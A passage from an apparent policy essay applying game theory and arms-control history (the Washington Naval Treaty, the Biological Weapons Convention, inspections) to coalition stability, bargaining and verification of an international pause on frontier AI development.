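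Iverson's scheme is one version of a third remedy, starting with a few large parties. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating only with the twenty or so largest emitters, arguing that emissions would fall even if they split into two or three competing treaties. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) suggests that founders should admit others in sequence, according to their preferences, so that the countries that want the least do not write the rules. But the founders may never get the large group they hoped for. Grabisch and colleagues describe Pavlova and de Zeeuw's model of unequal countries, in which a coalition grows large only by including countries that contribute little, so emissions hardly fall.

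### What an exit would set off

In all these calculations, a party considering leaving assumes that everyone else will stay. That is often unrealistic, because one departure can lead to another. A coalition has farsighted stability if no member would leave after thinking through the whole chain of reactions. Chwe formalized this idea in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, where a group considers that its action might prompt a second group to react, then a third, and so on without limit.

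In the ten-party example, the answer changes if members are farsighted. Suppose one member leaves a group of six. The remaining five are not stable, so two more leave, one after the other, and three are left. The party that left first ends up with 6, but it would have had 7 by staying, so a farsighted member stays. The table shows the result of applying the same reasoning to each group size in turn.

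| Members | Each member gets | If one leaves, the group shrinks to | The leaver ends up with | Does it leave? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 6 | No |
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 12 | Yes |
| 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 | Yes |
| 9 | 13 | 6 | 12 | No |
| 10 | 15 | 9 | 18 | Yes |

Groups of three, six and nine can now all last. A group of six would probably grow to nine, because three outsiders that joined together would each get 13 instead of 12. So even without any penalty, farsighted parties could end up with nine of the ten holding back and one free rider.

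This is more hopeful than Barrett's result, but it depends on all the parties foreseeing the same chain of exits, and nobody can know for sure how others will respond. Grabisch and colleagues place farsightedness between two extremes, the optimistic assumption that everyone else will stay and the pessimistic one that the whole group will collapse. The parties that remain determine how far the chain runs. Ray and Vohra (2015), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, criticise an earlier theory by John Harsanyi because it lets a group that objects to an outcome also dictate what players elsewhere receive, a power their own version removes.

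The table also shows only each party's final payoff. A member that leaves the group of nine gets 16 until the next one follows, and only later drops to 12. Such a brief gain may not matter much in a fishing or climate treaty, but in an AI race a few months' lead could be worth more than everything that comes after, in which case a party would leave even though it foresaw the collapse.

### What good compliance shows

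States comply with most of their treaties, with little enforcement. In the 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded that enforcement was largely unnecessary. They attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, limited capacity or social and economic change, and recommended discussion, technical help and transparency as remedies. Downs and colleagues reply that states choose which treaties to sign, and seldom negotiate ones they expect to break. They compare the earlier scholars' reasoning to that of a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes than they did before a 75% cut in rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsing is pointless, overlooking the possibility that the orchestras switched to easier music.

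They argue that what matters is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if cheating leads to a two-period suspension of the treaty. A deeper cut raises the temptation to cheat faster than it raises the benefit of the treaty, so it requires a longer suspension. Even a permanent suspension cannot support a cut deeper than about 37%.

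The historical cases that Downs and colleagues review mostly fit their argument. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of warheads and bombs to grow by 50% to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was the most ambitious arms agreement of its time and had the most violations. Some late Cold War agreements cut arsenals deeply without any enforcement provisions, which seems to count against the argument. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have built without the agreements.

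Deep agreements can work when the penalty is large enough. For more than twenty years, oil tankers discharged between 3 and 30 times as much oil as international rules allowed. New rules from 1978 required them to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect.

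Since tougher terms need more enforcement, the founders of an agreement may have to choose between many members and deep commitments. Downs and colleagues suggested in 1996 that this may be why many deeply cooperative bodies have few members, though they did not know whether the trade-off was real. The evidence is still mixed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, argues that the trade-off can appear over time even if an agreement starts out broad and deep, because each new member makes it harder to reach the consensus that further steps require.

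### Applying the test to AI

Agreements on AI have an advantage over those on climate change because few parties matter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and that a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. When only a handful of developers can build a frontier model, each departure noticeably changes the outcome, as in a small cartel.

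Outsiders, however, are a bigger problem for members of an AI pause than for members of a climate treaty. An outsider to a climate treaty enjoys the cleaner air, but an outsider to an AI pause also gains ground on everyone who has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies that set their own pace, the company that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds that a leader that moves more slowly than the follower advances through its own research will lose the lead unless it finishes first. How fast an outsider catches up therefore depends on how much of its progress comes from its own research rather than from copying the leader.

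Adding this rivalry to the ten-party example changes who has to be in the group. Suppose each outsider also takes 1 from each member. Three members would now lose 6 each by holding back, and a group would need at least six members for them to gain by it. If one outsider could take more than 13 from each member, for instance by reaching a decisive lead, even nine members would not hold back without the tenth.

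That makes the agreement all or nothing. The minimum-participation clause was weak because the other nine would carry on after one party left. Here they would not, so a party that left openly would end up with 0 instead of 15. But this deters a party only if the others would notice its exit in time to resume work and catch up. The all-or-nothing design also lets one capable developer prevent any agreement by refusing to join.

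The developers most likely to refuse are those that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They often have their own reasons to continue. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral presents its open models as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. A government that supports such a company for that reason would give up a way to gain sovereignty, as well as sales, if it agreed to a pause. If it joined late, it could not take back the models already released.

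Open models also weaken the obvious penalty, which is to deny outsiders access to the members' best systems. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, shows that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something comparable. In the paper's illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after about 1.43. After one year, 61% of these adversaries and half of the defenders would have a substitute. The routes to a substitute include theft, foreign releases and copying from a model's answers. Each route adds to the overall rate at which substitutes are found, so closing one removes only its share. The penalty would have little effect on an outsider that builds its own models. Chips are harder to replace, but denying them takes a coalition of suppliers, which has its own stability problems.

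Members can also make leaving less attractive by limiting what the first one to leave would gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares possible agreements by how much they would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. Although a state can suddenly break an agreement that relies on verification, the paper argues that such an agreement would probably be more stable if the checks work, because it would make it harder for a defector to build a large lead.

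Most AI agreements so far have avoided these difficulties by being shallow. The White House accord does not require the six companies that signed it to pace, so even if they all meet its terms, by the standard of Downs and colleagues that will be little evidence that they would keep a promise to do so. Measuring the accord's depth would require comparing each commitment with what each company already planned to do before it signed. Anthropic's six-week delay is deeper, since it moved the date of a training run, but Anthropic made that promise alone.

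## Setting terms that both leader and follower accept

Parties that would all gain from an agreement still have to settle on one version of it. Usually they would all prefer any of several versions to no deal, but they rank those versions differently. Game theorists call this a bargaining problem. A leader and a follower in AI face this problem whenever they discuss a slowdown, because almost any limit suits one of them better than the other.

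### Splitting the gain between two parties

Suppose an agreement between two states is worth 100 in total, which they can divide as they like. Without it, the leader would get 45 and the follower 25. These outside options add up to 70, so the agreement creates a gain of 30. Neither state will accept less than its outside option, so the leader's share can be anywhere from 45 to 75.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties would choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains. In this example each gains 15, so the leader gets 60 and the follower 40. The product is 15 × 15 = 225, whereas a split of 65 and 35 would give only 20 × 10 = 200. The follower gets less in total because it would have done worse without a deal.

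A party can therefore increase its share without changing the agreement, by making the other's outside option worse. If pressure cuts the follower's outside option from 25 to 15, the total gain from agreeing rises to 40. Each side gains 20, so the leader gets 65 and the follower gets 35.

In this example, the leader gets 50 plus half the difference between the two outside options. Pressure that lowers both outside options equally doesn't help the leader. With outside options of 35 and 15, the split is still 60 and 40. The follower also has to believe the threat. If it sees only an even chance that the leader would carry out a threat that lowers only the follower's outside option, that option is worth 20 on average, and the leader gets 62.5 instead of 65.

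Nash's solution assumes that both parties know each other's outside options, but in practice each has a reason to exaggerate its own. If the leader claims it could get 60 alone and the follower claims it could get 45, the claims add up to 105. The talks may then break down, even though a deal would have left both better off.

### When a pair can leave the third party out

With three parties, each also has to consider what the other two could do without it. Suppose that any two can secure benefits worth 6, and that all three together can secure 8. They agree to split the 8 into 3, 3 and 2. The third party then offers the first 3.5 to leave out the second, and keeps 2.5 for itself. The second, left with nothing, offers the third an even split of 3 each. The first now has nothing and can make a better offer to one of the others, and the bidding could continue indefinitely.

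The core is the set of ways to divide the gains such that no subgroup could do better on its own. In this example, the core is empty. A stable division would have to give each pair at least 6, which adds up to 18 across the three pairs. That sum counts each party twice, so the total gains would have to be at least 9. If the total were exactly 9, the only stable division would be 3 each, because a party that got more would leave the other two with less than 6. If the total were 12, any division would be stable as long as no party got more than 6.

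A sponsor that added 1 to the original 8 could therefore make an agreement possible. Reducing what a pair can secure by itself could also work, and in an AI pause this may happen anyway. If the third party raced ahead while the other two held back, the pair might secure only 4. A total of 8 would then be enough, and any division that gave nobody more than 4 would be stable. The rivalry that makes a pause depend on all three joining therefore also leaves more room to agree on terms. Safety research is different, since two companies can pool their work without losing much to a third that stays out.

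### Why patient parties can take longer to agree

Parties that care more about the future have more reason to keep an agreement, but *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) shows that the same patience can make the agreement harder to reach.

His model has two stages. Two states first choose between two deals, each favouring a different state. Both hold out until one concedes, though both are worse off without an agreement. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that cheats gains until the other notices and stops cooperating for good.

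Suppose cooperation produces 1 a year, and each deal gives 0.8 of it to one state and 0.2 to the other. Without an agreement, each state loses 1 a year. A state that cheats gets 1.5 a year until the other notices. The discount rate is how much less the states value a benefit for each year they have to wait. It is higher if they are impatient or expect the agreement to become irrelevant soon. The table applies Fearon's formulas to this example.

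| Discount rate | Deal holds if the other state notices cheating within | Average wait for a deal if neither concedes at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% a year | 16 months | 6 months |
| 25% a year | 31 months | 12 months |
| 10% a year | 6.5 years | 2.5 years |

The formula for the average wait is

*D* / (*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *D*))

where *D* is the difference between the two deals (0.6 here), *r* is the discount rate, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement. As *r* falls, the wait grows. A patient state gains more from winning the better terms, because it values all the years in which it will enjoy them, and it minds the delay less.

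Lopsided terms are also harder to enforce, since the state with the worse share has more to gain by cheating. At a discount rate of 25%, an even split would hold even if cheating stayed hidden for 44 months, compared with 31 months for a lopsided split. But a state that suffers more without an agreement will accept worse terms, so pressure can make an unequal deal easier to enforce while the pressure lasts.

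Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War, which he interprets as two sides holding out. In a June 1955 memo, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He concluded that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". Governments also held out in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, making the key concessions only on the eve of a deadline, when the American negotiators were about to lose the authority Congress had given them.

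This evidence is suggestive at best. It is hard to measure how much a government discounts the future, and Fearon notes that complexity and domestic politics also delay agreements. The result is clearest when only two deals are possible. If the parties can propose any split, some models predict immediate agreement and others a long delay. Downs and colleagues also argued that states seldom negotiate agreements they expect to break, so researchers who study only serious negotiations may underestimate the problem of cheating.

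In Fearon's model, states also settle faster when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time. On that reasoning, a slowdown of a few months should be easier to negotiate than a permanent limit on AI, because less depends on the exact terms. But each side would also have less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building expensive new battleships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy to stop. The treaty (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, the largest gun-armed warships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies. The five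 countries also agreed to scrap many existing and unfinished ships and, with a few exceptions, to start no new ones for ten years.

Japan asked for 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60%. It had no good alternative to a deal, because it expected to lose an arms race against a much larger industrial economy. Katō Tomosaburō, the naval minister who led the Japanese delegation, recognised that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. American codebreakers had read the delegation's instructions and knew that it could settle for 60%, so the United States could hold out for that figure at little risk.

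Japan accepted the lower ratio in return for a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. For the United States, the freeze covered the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii, and for Britain it covered Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same freeze on Formosa, the Kuriles and several other island groups, but not on its main islands. An American fleet crossing the Pacific to fight Japan would have no strongly defended base nearby, so Japan's smaller fleet would count for more in its own waters. The freeze therefore compensated Japan without changing the ratio.

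The treaty also capped each navy's total tonnage of aircraft carriers, but not of cruisers or smaller warships. None of those ships could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but each navy could have as many as it liked. The navies then competed in cruisers, building many of them right up to the limit. The three main powers failed to agree on a remedy at Geneva in 1927, but in the London treaty of 1930 they also capped the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* includes another of the London treaty's terms, a promise to start no replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. An AI agreement that capped only the size of training runs could similarly lead developers to put more effort into better algorithms or into giving finished models more computing power.

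The ratio remained unpopular in the Japanese navy, where a group of officers, the Fleet Faction, wanted parity with the United States. The treaty was to last until the end of 1936 and would continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice, which would end it for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934. It left the next naval conference in January 1936, after the others refused it parity.

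Britain, the United States and France signed a successor treaty without Japan in March 1936. Its preamble, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, gives its purpose as limiting naval forces and exchanging information about construction. The treaty reduced the largest permitted gun on a capital ship from 16 inches to 14, but the limit would return to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted 14 by April 1937. Japan did not, so the limit rose. The members could also exceed the treaty's limits if an outsider did, and in 1938 they raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000.

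These clauses made the treaty safer to sign, because no member had to fall behind a navy outside it. They might also have discouraged outsiders from building bigger ships, since they could expect the members to match them. But Japan built bigger ships anyway, and the limits rose until they barely restrained the members.

### A freeze locks in second place

An AI agreement that froze the United States and China at their current positions would keep China behind for as long as it lasted. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. The article recommends that the United States be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to obtain a deal that limits both sides.

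The earlier numbers show how such a threat could work. Suppose a freeze is worth 100 in total, with 80 going to the leader and 20 to the follower because the freeze preserves the lead. The follower would get 25 without an agreement, so it refuses, even though the freeze creates a joint gain of 30. If throttling would reduce that 25 to 15, the follower would be better off accepting 20. But it may still hold out for more, since Nash's solution would now give it 35, so the threat makes a deal possible without forcing China to accept whatever terms the United States prefers.

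The threat is unlikely to work if China doubts that the United States would carry it out, and recent policy gives China some reason for doubt. Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026) describes how the Trump administration let the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China in August 2025, in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it allowed sales of the more capable H200 chip. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the change to fear of trade disruption, and argues that China gave little in return and did not want the chips. If that is right, throttling would hurt the United States too, and withholding those chips would do little to weaken China's outside option.

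Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to computing power whether or not there is a deal. In his first essay on pacing, he asked the US government to stop China from buying powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. He also wanted tougher action against chip smugglers and against Chinese use of foreign data centres over the internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again supports coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". His company, Anthropic, also argues that democracies lead in computing power and should not make it easier for China to catch up.

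Controls that stay in place whatever China does are a poor bargaining tool, because pressure gives a party a reason to sign only if signing would end or prevent it. If the controls lower the follower's payoff by 10 with or without an agreement, the freeze is worth 10 to it and its outside option is worth 15, so it still refuses. Amodei's position makes more sense as a way to protect the American lead, which he thinks allows the United States to slow down at all. But the United States would then have to offer something else.

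Another objection is that a deal needs trust as well as leverage, and pressure lowers trust. In the earlier stag hunt with catastrophe risks of 50% and 60%, a state held back only if it was at least two-thirds sure that its rival would too. If a trade threat reduced the state's confidence from 75% to 60%, it would race instead of holding back, even if the threat had also secured better terms for its rival.

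*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported Beijing's angry reply to Amodei's first essay within two days of the essay's publication. But China already opposed the chip controls, so one hostile statement doesn't show that trust fell. Less than two weeks later, the two governments announced their channel for AI incidents. The channel required little trust because neither government promised to slow down, and a pacing agreement would be a harder test.

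### Paying a rival to hold back

The leader could also pay the follower to accept a freeze. If the freeze is worth 80 to the leader and 20 to the follower, and their outside options are worth 45 and 25 respectively, any payment between 5 and 35 would leave both better off. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the payment would be 20. Pressure that reduced the follower's outside option to 15 would lower the payment to 15, so the leader can use pressure and payment together.

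The follower may also need to make concessions to the leader if an agreement would make the two sides equal. Suppose a deal would split the 100 evenly, but without one the leader could get 55 and the follower only 15. The leader would refuse unless the follower gave up at least 5. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that such concessions could win over a reluctant leader. It also finds that they may not be necessary, because under plausible assumptions even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race could prefer to join.

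Chips are an obvious incentive to offer China, but they make the agreement harder to enforce. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that is six months behind a leader that has stopped. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it from breaking the agreement then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Money or market access would speed up the follower's research less, although money can buy chips.

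The parties could instead promise to share the winner's gains. Tan models two rivals that each release their AI once its value is high enough that being first is worth more than being second. If the loser gets nothing, they release it early, even when the risk of catastrophe makes doing so a bad bet for both. Giving the loser a quarter of the gains doubles the value at which they would rush, and an equal split removes the motive to rush. One version is a windfall clause, under which the winner distributes part of its profits. But this creates a commitment problem, because the winner would have to pay only after it had won.

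*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) extends Tan's model to companies that trade resources. An intermediary, the matchmaker, pairs companies that would gain by sharing computing power, data or research. It charges them a fee for each deal and spends the money on AI safety research. A Pigouvian tax is equal to the harm that an activity does to others.

Without the fee, sharing makes the race more dangerous. Each deal makes both companies' AI more valuable, so they reach the point of release sooner and have less time for safety work. Kapelko therefore sets the fee equal to the extra damage the deal is expected to cause. Companies would still use the matchmaker as long as the fee was less than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging one themselves.

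Two companies that had already met through the matchmaker might try to deal directly to avoid the next fee. Suppose a deal is worth 5 to each company and costs each a fee of 2, for a net gain of 3. Dealing directly saves each company 2 once, but if the matchmaker finds out and excludes them, each loses 3 in every later round. With one deal per round, paying the fee is better if they value a gain in the next round at more than 0.4 times the same gain now.

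Kapelko proves that the scheme would eventually end the dangerous rush to release, provided that little of the safety research also makes AI more capable. Above a certain level of this leakage, more deals can't make the safety fund win its race against the companies. The tolerable level is lower when more safety work remains and when the companies are closer to release. Even without leakage, doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed by only about 29% if safety research starts from a low level. Kapelko acknowledges that several of the quantities needed to set the fee have no standard measure.

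The model does not include a payment from one racer to another for holding back, so it can't show what that restraint would cost. Its main lesson for side payments is that resources for building AI are dangerous to use as payment unless something offsets the speed they add. Kapelko considers a direct match between the American and Chinese government programmes highly unlikely, because export and investment controls on both sides obstruct almost any joint research.

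## Catching a secret advance in time to answer it

A party to an agreement can keep developing AI in secret. How tempting this is depends on how long the cheating would stay hidden and what the other parties could still do once they discovered it.

### How long cheating can stay hidden

The limit on hidden cheating in the earlier prisoner's dilemma is one case of a general formula. Suppose that each party gets *C* per period while both keep an agreement. A party that cheats unseen gets *D*, and both get *P* once the other has found out and stopped cooperating for good. As before, δ is the weight on the next period relative to the present one. If discovery takes *L* periods, the cheater gets *D* for *L* periods and *P* from then on, so complying is at least as good when

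*C*/(1 − δ) ≥ *D*(1 − δ^*L*)/(1 − δ) + *P*δ^*L*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ^*L* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*)

The left side is the weight a party puts on the first period of punishment, and this weight shrinks as the delay grows. The right side compares what the party gains by cheating with what it loses if it is caught.

With *C* at 3, *D* at 5 and *P* at 1, the right side is one half. If δ is 0.9 per quarter, the left side is 0.53 after six quarters and 0.48 after seven, so the agreement survives a delay of six quarters but not seven. Reducing *P* to 0 raises the longest delay it can survive to eight quarters, so a harsher punishment can make up for slower detection.

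Detection also works better if the cheater can't predict when it will happen. Suppose inspectors have a one-in-nine chance of finding a violation each quarter. They take nine quarters on average, and a cheater who could count on having that long would not be deterred. But the inspectors may find the violation after only one quarter of gains, and in this example that risk is just enough to deter the cheater.

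The formula also assumes that the punishment still works when it comes, which a decisive lead in AI could prevent.

### The response window during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, models how much time a country would have to respond to a rival's secret advance. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind it both pause. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already worked out. Its catch-up time is how long it needs to reach the leader's frozen level. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

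Catching up takes longer than the six-month lead suggests, because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Suppose the gap is 100 and the follower at first closes it by 16.7 a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from learning. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But learning shrinks in proportion to the gap and adds only about 6.6 a month at the halfway point, so the follower needs 12 months. It would catch up in six if the full 16.7 a month came from its own research.

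The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speeds up with its square root. After 24 months, the follower has 16 times as much computing power and could do its own research four times as fast. Its catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.74, although neither country has cheated and the visible gap is the same.

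Deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring when there is less time to answer it. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1 in an open race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. If the other country discovers the advance in time, the cheater ends up in the open race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, since a 32% chance of 1 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average about 2.5. Achieving that chance in a shorter window costs more, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

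| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Below the gain of 1.5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The loss equals the gain when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the leader can restart without delay, the follower's catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the two countries can no longer sustain the agreement. If the leader needed two months to restart, they could no longer sustain it after month 10.9.

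The agreement would last longer, until month 25.5, if both countries also committed to the same safety research and verified it, because cooperation would be safer and so more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a cheater to catch up before it ended, so the game would no longer apply. Doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. In this model, only the growth of computing power shortens the window, so a pause that also froze the stock of chips would keep the window from shrinking.

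These dates describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The main assumptions are:

- The window for catching a secret advance by the leader stays at 12 months. If it also shrank as computing power grew, the agreement could fail at month 12.4.
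- Overtaking the leader's frozen level is decisive in itself. In the simulation, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still reach the final milestone first.
- Findings are always true, and both countries see them.
- Each country decides once whether to cheat, and a cheater cannot stop or hide again.
- The two countries have equal stakes, which stay the same throughout the pause.
- Monitoring costs resources but reveals no secrets.

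Even where the model supports an agreement, the agreement offers limited protection. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance would succeed 68% of the time, so compliance depends on a potential cheater finding those odds unattractive. To hold the chance of success to 10%, a government would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which would cost about 5.2, far more than the gain of 1.5.

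A high risk of catastrophe makes a pause attractive, but it also weakens the leader's threat to restart the race if the follower cheats. In the scenario from which Gan takes the timings, a full race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather keep waiting than race. Its threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

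### Why states refuse inspectors

Rivals could save money by limiting their arms, and they could prove compliance by allowing inspections, yet they rarely make such deals. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspections also expose military secrets. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival could exploit the information. In their model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing except compliance, however tempting it is to cheat.

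With Gan's payoffs, inspections must give at least a 32% chance of timely discovery. Suppose they also reveal the rival's weaknesses to the inspecting state, so that breaking the deal to exploit them is worth 1 + 3*x*, where *x* is the chance of discovery. The inspecting state keeps a deal worth 2.5 as long as *x* is at most 50%, so any level of inspection between 32% and 50% works. If inspections reveal twice as much, so that breaking the deal is worth 1 + 6*x*, the limit falls to 25%. No level works then, because the limit is below the required 32%.

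Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq after the Gulf War as one of their cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspections. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. To be sure the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to the palaces where he lived and to the security office that hid the programmes and protected him. American officials took his refusal as a sign that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

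The trade-off also helps explain what the great powers limited between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, since civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. In the Cold War, satellites could monitor missile silos without inspectors. The superpowers accepted inspections for the INF Treaty of 1987 only after finding a way to make them less revealing.

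The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share makes the trade-off important, but doesn't show that the trade-off was the main obstacle in each case. Iraq, for instance, planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so it may not have wanted a permanent deal. Domestic politics also affects when states accept monitoring. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible. States that had expected deception then take a risk on intensive verification, while those that had relied on informal understandings prefer light monitoring.

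Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for capabilities that are small, quick to produce at many sites and hard to tell from civilian ones. AI software has all of these features. The data centres that run it are easier to see, but they may hold a company's trade secrets or a military's plans.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how long a violation can last when an agreement has no verification. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

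The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

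By then the programme had run for 14 years under the treaty, or 56 quarters, while the agreement in the earlier example could survive only six. The treaty also provided little punishment for cheating. In the formula, the other side responds to cheating by cheating too, but the United States had no wish to rebuild weapons it considered of little military use. The other members' restraint therefore didn't depend on Soviet compliance, which helps explain why the treaty survived the violation. An AI pause would be less likely to survive one, because each country would hold back only if its rival did.

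Inspections might not have solved the problem, because work on biological weapons looks much like work on vaccines. Members negotiated a verification protocol in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would miss cheats and put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

Finding a violation is also of little use if nobody acts on it. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington typically avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process, and then keeps complying with an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. The delay *L* in the formula should therefore run until the response, which can come much later than the discovery.

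### What inspectors could check in AI

An AI agreement could rely on physical evidence that the biological weapons treaty lacked. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres and finding hidden ones. Tracking new chips looks feasible because few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

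Inspectors could begin work at a known data centre with existing methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding form of assurance, which adds destructive hardware tests and constant checks for active deception, is not yet feasible.

Electricity readings could help inspectors detect secret training between visits. Training a model repeats the same cycle of calculations, so its power use follows a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites earlier work in which a probe on a chip's power cables could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy. Inspectors would rarely get that close, so the paper also tests readings from a whole facility's meter. Over a day, the most effective disguise escaped detection in 13% of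 runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm, so a positive reading would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

Inspectors could also monitor the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to track all the data entering and leaving a cluster without a chip that both sides trust. The paper leaves open how to check that the operator's declared work follows the rules.

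Gan's example needs only a 32% chance of detection over a whole year at the start of a pause, so a daily detection rate of 87% is far better than required. A cheater would therefore do better to use a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot sites with the equivalent of about 10,000 or more H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 draws 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 chips is harder to tell from an ordinary building's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Inspectors can't rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is trying to hide it. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

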